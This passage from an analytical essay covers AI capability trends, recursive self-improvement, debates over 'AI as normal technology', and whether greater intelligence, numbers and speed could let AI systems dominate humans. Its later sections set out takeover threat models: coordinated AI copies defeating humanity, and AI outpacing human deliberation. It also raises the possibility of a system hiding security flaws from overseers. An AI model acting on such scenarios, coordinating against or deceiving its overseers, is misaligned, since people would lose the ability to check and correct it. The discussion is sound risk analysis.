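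The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours, more than three working days, by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The trend is more certain than the figure of 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Tenfold increases in the horizon are also not all equally impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time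 horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers a computer can usually check. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they resemble a freelancer on the first day more than an employee who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These differences are a good reason not to treat 27 hours as three days of anybody's job, but less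 of a reason to doubt that agents are improving.

### Doing many kinds of work

Most machines are useful for one kind of work, such as harvesting grain. Ordinary computers are far more flexible, but someone has to write a program for each use. Developers of general-purpose AI train one model on a broad range of material, and other people then apply it to translation, law or chemistry, often just by describing what they want.

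This breadth can be misleading. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a task may be new to the user and still closely resemble something in the model's training data. Unsolved problems are a better test, since nobody had written down the answers. Djbinder, writing on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, was proved using AI in November.

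In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier noted that many researchers had expected 2, so the system could hardly have found the answer by repeating what experts believed.

Mathematics also suits the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it cannot easily check whether a research question was worth asking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work with answers that are harder to check may not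 have sped up in the same way.

METR's latest tests included some of that work. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So current AI works across many fields but is weakest where people struggle to agree on what makes a good answer.

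### Copies and other tools

A company that has trained one model to read X-rays can run another thousand copies as soon as it has the chips and electricity, while a country that wants another thousand doctors has to educate a thousand people. People have always been able to copy software, and the Morris worm copied itself, but the ability to copy a broad set of learned skills this way is new.

A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same tumour, whereas doctors trained in different places make different mistakes, so one may notice what another missed. The copies also need the hospital's records and permission to use them, and they may coordinate badly. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work they will do.

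Tool use has older precedents too. A factory robot can put down a drill and pick up a welding torch, but an engineer has to plan the exchange. Toolformer, a language model from 2023, learned when to call on programs such as a calculator, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Such tools make up for some of a model's weaknesses, such as poor arithmetic. A model's effects therefore depend on what people connect it to. Even a very clever agent cannot delete a customer database that it can only read, though it could still give bad advice to an employee who can.

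### Helping to build the next system

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but AI can now do more of the work. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, produced research ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about the results, all in a setting that people supplied. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, used language models to propose changes to programs, tested the changes automatically and built on the best ones. It improved some of the infrastructure used to train AI, an early example of AI speeding up AI development.

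The share of such work that AI does has since grown quickly. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The second estimate is less reliable because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and "leading" research is harder to define than writing code.

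Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI removes 90% of that, they save 36% of their time. A project then takes 64% as long, so the work goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the speed-up could not exceed about 1.7 times until AI also helped with the other 60%, which researchers spend choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results mean.

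### Why the combination matters

Each of the five properties is fairly limited on its own. A thermostat acts unattended but can only control the heating. A computer worm spreads but cannot change its plan. A lathe can help make a better lathe, but only when a machinist uses it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the difference between AI and earlier technology is "combinatorial" because general-purpose models make it easier to connect these abilities in one system. An agent might find a fault in a company's software, use other programs to test a repair, remember what failed, and then do the same for ten thousand other companies.

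The most defensible claim seems to be that AI is new in how it combines these abilities. This also gives sceptics an argument, because people can remove parts of the combination. They can withhold passwords, limit how long an agent runs, or require approval before it spends money. States and companies, such as the East India Company, already combined most of these abilities, but they needed people for nearly every part of the work. An AI system could differ by having the same range of abilities without depending on people in this way, though no current system has shown that it can do so completely.

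### Good's intelligence explosion

The fifth property, helping to build successors, has led some people to expect a sudden change. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

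People now often call this process recursive self-improvement. Later versions of the argument do not require the first machine to surpass everyone at everything, because AI that helps with AI research could start the loop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the feedback could also run through hardware, if AI helped to design better chips and produce more of them. Better AI also attracts investment, which pays for more research.

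Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would keep coming quickly. Each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). New ideas tend to get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In his best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

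Thorstad also argues that progress usually needs several things at once, so a shortage of any one can hold it up, as when a brilliant chip designer has to wait for a factory. He notes that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. He thinks those who predict such an extraordinary event should supply much better evidence than they have.

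In a simple model, the dispute over diminishing returns depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose that AI's research ability takes T months to double the first time. After each doubling, research goes s times as fast, but the next doubling needs h times as much research. The second doubling then takes T × h/s months, the third T × (h/s)², and so on. If T is 12, s is 3 and h is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the whole series would fit into two years if nothing else intervened. If s is 2 and h is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

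Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the speed-up from better AI. In the chip example, an 18-fold increase over about twenty doublings means that each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. That is a modest rate of decline, and because chips did not become researchers, their improvement did little to replace the people designing them. But an estimate for one technology cannot simply be applied to AI. The model also leaves out Thorstad's bottlenecks. If experiments need computing power that takes years to build, doubling the number or quality of researchers may achieve very little.

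### What the evidence on AI research shows

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

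Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The evidence makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing important to its own development, but it does not establish that an explosion has begun. In the model above, an explosion depends on whether each speed-up produces the next one faster, and a single doubling of the pace cannot show that. The estimated range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a useful productivity gain and a dramatic change. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the remaining research will be about as easy to automate as the research already automated, but companies usually automate the easier parts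 of a job first.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to Thorstad's objection. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it.

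Many AI researchers nevertheless expect rapid change. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which more than half of those who answered the question thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Researchers know more than most people about how AI works, but like everyone else, they have never seen economies grow ten times faster.

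### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the best-known alternative to this picture, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it is a mistake to treat it like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

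Their prediction depends on separating three stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is the decision to use them. *Diffusion* follows adoption and is the slower spread of a technology through the economy as people reorganise their work around it. A laboratory might invent a better way to read scans in one year. A company may then spend two years making a product that works with hospital records, and hospitals may need ten more to buy it, train their staff and decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

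The benefits of electricity took nearly forty years from the first power stations to appear clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades as well, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

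Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. As AI takes over tasks, they expect more of people's work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking its results. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they reject the prospect of a sudden takeoff. Because they expect gradual change, they favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over drastic attempts to stop AI from becoming too powerful. They argue that such attempts would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology.

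The view is more modest than some of its supporters make it sound. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it. They also say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is already much more advanced than in 2025. Someone could therefore accept their account of the next few decades and still worry that AI will threaten human dominance later.

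In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper distinguishes two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether human institutions will limit how fast it does so. Many AI executives say yes to the first and largely ignore the second. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who also believe that a superintelligence would overcome any obstacles. Others take the obstacles seriously but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think that AI is transformative, that institutions will limit how fast it changes society, and that those institutions need serious reform.

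Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how their view differs from plain scepticism. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Enthusiasts tend to overlook the trials, while sceptics tend to end their argument with them. Kapoor and colleagues would ask which parts of a trial could safely be made faster. This approach is sensible but awkward for their argument, because it means that the obstacles slowing AI down are partly a matter of choice, and they want to remove some of them.

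They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure whether it is happening. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is better evidence about full automation than a score on a programming test. But AI could still speed up research a great deal, since an assistant that cannot write a publishable paper can still run most of the experiments for one.

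The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, goes further in arguing for continuity. Its *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published in September 2025, traces AI's ideas from Turing's work in the 1930s through the neural networks of the 1940s and the machine learning of the 1950s to the statistical methods of the 1990s. It attributes the success of recent systems to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than any fundamental breakthrough. ITIF doubts that AI will change society even as much as electricity did. It also expects no clear moment when narrow AI becomes general, and thinks people can manage the risks as they managed earlier ones, by adjusting rules and practices over time.

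The history is largely right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than ITIF draws. A technology can develop gradually and still end up doing something that earlier versions could not. Similarly, parents lose control over their children even though no single day marks the start of adulthood. Gradual change may even make a loss of control harder to notice. ITIF makes a stronger point when it says that AI alone cannot grow food or mend pipes, because this dependence on people would limit any machine that tried to take over.

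### Where the two sides disagree

Kapoor and colleagues accept much of what worries other people, including that AI is general-purpose, is improving fast and might automate parts of AI research. ITIF accepts less, but it too expects AI systems to become more flexible and accurate. Their main disagreement with those who are alarmed is about how quickly AI's abilities will turn into influence over the world, and whether people will keep control as that happens.

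The examples of slow adoption come mostly from places such as hospitals and factories, where adopting a new technology involves many people. An AI company can start using its own model the day training finishes. It already has the necessary experts and computers, it needs no clinical trial, and competition gives it a strong reason to hurry. The acceleration METR reported comes from this kind of company. Slow adoption elsewhere might therefore do little to slow AI development, and could leave the rest of society with much more powerful systems to adapt to at once. However, the most useful research may need judgement that AI still lacks and computing power that takes companies time to build.

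Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid AI they cannot control, because it would make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is convincing when the mistakes are obvious and harm the company itself. A firm whose agent orders thousands of the wrong product, for example, will soon stop letting it spend money. The incentive is much weaker if an agent does excellent work for years while its owners gradually stop checking it, or if its mistakes harm other people instead.

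## Does greater intelligence bring dominance?

Intelligence may not be what put humans in charge of other species. This weakens the case made by people who fear losing control to machines, who often reason that humans rule other animals because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans would presumably rule humans. People made this comparison long before there were computers.

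### From Butler to the gorilla problem

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were building their own successors as rulers of the Earth. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he wrote that machines were evolving as animals had, except that people selected the useful ones. He expected machines' growing ability to regulate themselves to do for them what intellect had done for humans. Eventually, he thought, people would be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off under machine rule.

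Butler was at least half joking, and his main argument was that machines were improving much faster than animals. But he thought machines would have a reason to treat people well, at least until they could reproduce by themselves, because they needed people to build, fuel and repair them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

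In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) imagined a machine that learned from experience, taught by a schoolmaster with one key for pleasure and another for pain. Once such machines existed, he thought, they would soon overtake human thinkers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain why being cleverer would put them in control.

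The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this worry the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but gorillas now survive only where people leave them room. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Humans came to dominate gorillas despite being far weaker. They didn't need to hate them either, since most of the harm came from hunters, loggers and farmers trying to make a living.

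Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed the comparison into a full argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species argument", because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. It has four premises:

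1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, so that they aim at outcomes people would not want.
4. The development of such systems would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

The conclusion is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that humans will lose control of their future.

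Ngo was most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, the third and the second, judging each on the assumption that those earlier in the list were true. He thought people could reasonably disagree about all of them. The fourth premise connects intelligence to dominance. Ngo expects the systems to gain control through better technology and coordination as well as greater intelligence, and thinks the outcome would depend partly on how well people cooperate with each other and how tightly they restrict the systems.

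The version of the argument people use in conversation leaves out most of the reasoning. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page on a research wiki, quotes a short form by Joseph Carlsmith. Its premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is that this is scary. Carlsmith finds it useful for prompting people's intuitions but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The biggest problem is that the premise assumes the machines would be more powerful than humans, which a sceptic would dispute. To persuade the sceptic, someone would have to show how intelligence leads to power.

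### Did cleverness put humans in charge?

Intelligence and dominance do not generally go together in animals. As AI Impacts points out, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. One could reply that elephants and moths rarely want the same things, or that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold that elephants have not reached. There may be such a threshold, but humans would be the only living species above it, so it is hard to say what would happen to a species, or a machine, that was further above it.

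The timing is also evidence against the claim that individual intelligence made humans dominant. Humans were few for nearly all of their history, and much of the replacement of wild mammals by humans and their livestock has happened since 1850. Human brains have hardly changed since then, so something else must explain most of the increase in human power.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture explains human dominance. People copy useful methods from each other, make small improvements and pass them on, so over many generations a group comes to know far more than any member could work out alone. Larger and better connected groups tend to accumulate more knowledge because they have more people to make improvements and more people to copy. Cooperation also matters because it lets people specialise and trade.

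One of Henrich's examples is Robert Burke and William Wills's expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861. On the way back, the explorers ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. They saw that the Yandruwandha made flour from nardoo, a kind of fern, and began to live on it too, but they grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to Henrich, the Yandruwandha made it much safer by preparing it in several steps, which included rinsing the flour with a lot of water. The explorers had left out these steps. Burke and Wills died, and their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

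The explorers were intelligent adults whose lives were at stake, but they could not work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations about preparing nardoo. The Yandruwandha did not need to understand the chemistry, because each generation could prepare the plant as its parents had.

Henrich also discusses a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at nearly everything, but their scores would partly measure culture, because adults have spent decades learning from other people.

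Henrich's evidence counts against the idea that humans are dominant because each of them is a brilliant problem-solver, but intelligence of some kind was still necessary. Somebody had to think of each improvement before others could copy it, and a gorilla would not learn to read even if it grew up surrounded by books. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2010 that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful.

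### What happened to the Neanderthals

In a 2015 talk, Nick Bostrom asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. Neanderthals were much more like modern humans than gorillas are, but they may not be a better test of whether greater intelligence brings dominance, because researchers do not know that they were less intelligent. Their brains were about as large as those of people today.

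Researchers also disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared, probably between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed causes into four compatible groups, which are population effects, environmental change, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding. Modern humans had children with Neanderthals, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so part of the Neanderthal population was absorbed rather than destroyed.

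Recent genetic work suggests that Neanderthals were already vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late European Neanderthals to a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, and finds that they were genetically very similar to each other before they vanished. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* finds that their effective population (roughly, the number of individuals whose genes reached later generations) was much smaller than that of modern humans. But the same paper found no significant build-up of harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals, which is evidence against a steady genetic decline towards extinction.

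Climate and geography may have made things worse for Neanderthals by trapping small groups in poor areas and isolating them from each other. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans. Modern humans could still have done Neanderthals great harm just by arriving, because both needed the same food and territory.

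Neanderthals are therefore poor evidence that the cleverer species wins. If anything, their disappearance suggests that one population may be able to replace another without being much more intelligent. It may be enough to be more numerous, have better links between groups, and want the same land. This is not very reassuring about AI, since machines might have some of these advantages without being exceptionally intelligent.

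### Knowledge that machines can share

If culture and cooperation explain human dominance, the second species argument needs to be about those abilities rather than individual cleverness. AI systems already have some of them. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model starts with much of the knowledge that humans accumulated over thousands of years.

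The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* describes Geoffrey Hinton's view that digital intelligence may have an unexpected advantage over human intelligence. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks machines may be better than people at sharing knowledge. He usually explains this by saying that many copies of a model can train on different data and then merge the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy gains what the others have learned. By contrast, a surgeon who has spent ten years learning an operation has to explain it to her students in words and correct their mistakes one at a time.

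Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) similarly argues that millions of AI systems that learned from their work and shared the results could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But the internal settings of most models in use today stay fixed after training, and what an agent learns from one customer usually does not reach the copy working for the next. Companies also have reasons to keep this knowledge separate, including privacy. Much useful knowledge has also never been written down. For example, a model trained on Burke's and Wills's journals would have learned that nardoo was food, but not how to make it safe.

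The comparison also leaves out that people can learn from machines, whereas gorillas cannot learn from human culture. A mathematician can study an AI-generated proof and use the method in her own work, so some of what makes machines more capable also makes people more capable. Learning from machines would protect people less if machines made discoveries faster than anyone could study them. People would then use the results as most of them use electricity, without being able to tell whether something was wrong.

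Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the power of groups. He argued in Information Age in 2025 that superintelligence already exists as collective human intelligence. No single person knows how to build a nuclear power station, but people together do, and competition between companies and between politicians helps to keep such collective power in check. He is right that a clever machine would face organised societies rather than individuals. But if a group can know and do far more than its members, a large group of AI systems could also be much more capable than we would expect from testing a single system.

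### Babies, presidents and calculators

Hinton has argued that greater intelligence generally brings control. Walsh quotes him telling the New York Times that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports that at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton named the only example he knew, a baby controlling its mother. He concluded that developers should try to make AI care for people as mothers care for their babies.

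A baby's influence over its parents is a real but limited exception to the idea that greater intelligence brings dominance. A baby can get its parents out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't decide where the family lives. Its influence also depends on their caring about it, and a neighbor who hears the same crying stays in bed. The parents would be just as intelligent if they didn't care, so the baby's influence comes from their motives. Intelligent machines might therefore serve less intelligent people if they had the right goals, as Hinton also argues. Developers would still have the difficult job of producing such goals.

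Walsh's other counterexample is that US presidents are not smarter than all US citizens. They still direct physicists and generals, and voters who know little about economics can dismiss a government full of economists. In companies, managers who cannot write code direct programmers. A manager can do this because she controls the budget, can see whether the product works, and can hire someone else. The programmers also mostly accept her authority and want their salaries. People could control smarter machines in similar ways as long as they held something the machines needed and could check the work. Checking the work is likely to become the harder condition to meet. A manager can tell that a website has crashed, but not that a programmer has hidden a security flaw in it.

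Two readers disputed Hinton's claim in letters to the Guardian, published as *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Rachel Withers said that people needed to be more realistic about how little they master, and George Burt discussed slavery and political oppression. Slavery is a strong counterexample to the idea that control goes to the more intelligent. Enslavers were not more intelligent than the people they enslaved, and in some places they were far outnumbered. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people outnumbered whites by more than ten to one. The enslavers kept control through weapons, law and extreme violence, until the enslaved people organised a revolt in 1791 that ended slavery there.

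Hinton sometimes makes a narrower claim. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him asking how many examples there are of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing". His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answered that there were none. This claim avoids the counterexamples of presidents, managers and enslavers, because the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the difference between people and gorillas. But it leaves very little evidence for the principle. In nearly every case of a much more intelligent creature controlling a much less intelligent one, the controller is human, so these cases cannot show whether intelligence or something else about humans is responsible.

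Whether greater intelligence brings dominance depends partly on the kind of intelligence. Calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic, and AI systems have now solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but neither ability has given machines authority over people. Ngo's argument is about the tasks by which people maintain control of the world, such as inventing technology and coordinating large societies. A machine that was superhuman at those tasks would be a more serious rival than one that was superhuman at algebra.

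Calculators also do not want anything. Ngo himself thinks that humans needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence to succeed. If so, a very intelligent machine with no such drive might have no more effect on human dominance than a very good calculator.

### Why numbers and speed may matter more than genius

A genius can do little alone. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, depended on some of the best physicists in the world, but most of the roughly 130,000 people it employed at its peak did other work, such as building factories, running machines and keeping accounts. An AI much cleverer than any physicist would still need people or machines to do that work.

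Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry about such a population even if none of them was a genius.

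Karnofsky supported this with an estimate of how many copies a developer could run. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a day, so a company that has just trained one has enough computing power to run a great many copies. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would provide 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He was imagining a system built around 2036, and both assumptions were very uncertain.

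The same method works for chips that already exist. It can be written as

N = C × u / w

Here N is the number of copies running at once, C is the number of operations per second the chips could perform at full speed, u is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and w is the number of operations per second one copy needs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, so C is about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second. If the chips run at full speed and w is Karnofsky's 10^14, N is about 317 million. This is close to his result, although he was counting the computing power behind one future system and this figure uses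 every AI chip in the world.

Chips do not run models at full speed. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI that they run at between 5% and 30% of full speed. Applying that range worldwide reduces the total to between 16 and 95 million copies. The value of w is even less certain. One common guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, ten times Karnofsky's figure, which would reduce the totals to a tenth.

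The table below also gives results for the chips that OpenAI used to run its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing power that year for running models rather than for research and training.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Copies, if each needs 10^14 operations a second | Copies, if each needs 10^15 |
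|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in operation | 16 to 95 million | 1.6 to 9.5 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models | 0.9 to 5.2 million | 90,000 to 520,000 |

A different method counts tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read and write, which avoids guessing how much calculation a human mind is worth. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thoughts of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a middle estimate of 7 million,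 with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

The token method gives a similar worldwide result. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that two types of Nvidia chip, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce about 500 million tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 on long agent tasks. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5. At that speed, the chips would produce 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 5 to 54 million workers at GPT-5's rate on software tasks. Both methods could be badly wrong, but both suggest that the number was probably in the millions or tens of millions at the end of 2025.

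Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had increased 4.6 times in a year. If the supply of chips kept growing at that rate, AI copies would outnumber human workers within several years, even if the models became no more efficient.

These copies are equivalent to people only for work that AI can already do. Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but they could not run a hospital. The totals also include all the chips, although rival companies own them and customers are already using most of them. Epoch AI notes that even 7 million full substitutes for people would be too few to transform the world economy. They could make far more difference in AI research, since the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them.

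Speed adds to the advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies that could take in information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as humans. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6% of its computing power. If ministers met for three days to decide how to respond to a dangerous system running at that speed, the system would have the equivalent of five months to prepare.

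Bottlenecks like those Thorstad described would still apply. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world and other software may limit how quickly AI can act.

Large numbers do not bring dominance by themselves. Ants vastly outnumber people but do not dominate them, and the East India Company ruled Bengal even though the region's farmers vastly outnumbered the Company's soldiers. The people of Saint-Domingue had the numbers to end slavery long before 1791, but they had to organise first. Copies of one AI model might organise more easily than people, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do. But fifty million copies answering unrelated questions for unrelated customers do not threaten human dominance. They would do so only if a large share worked towards the same end, and people either could not stop them or did not notice in time.

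## Can a machine have goals of its own?

A chess program can beat every human player without wanting to win in the way that people want things. Whether it has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and the same problem arises with whether a machine could intend to take power. Saying that a machine has a goal may mean that assuming one is the easiest way to predict its behaviour, that it makes plans, or that it cares how things turn out. A machine could fit the first meaning without making plans, and it could make plans without caring about the outcome.

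### What people mean by intent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. One of his main examples was a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its next move from its code, but this would take far too long. The opponent can much more easily assume that the computer wants to win and ask what a good player would do. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires amounts to little more than being reliably predictable in this way.

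The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's path is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and the claim that machines cannot have goals would not reassure a pilot trying to escape it.

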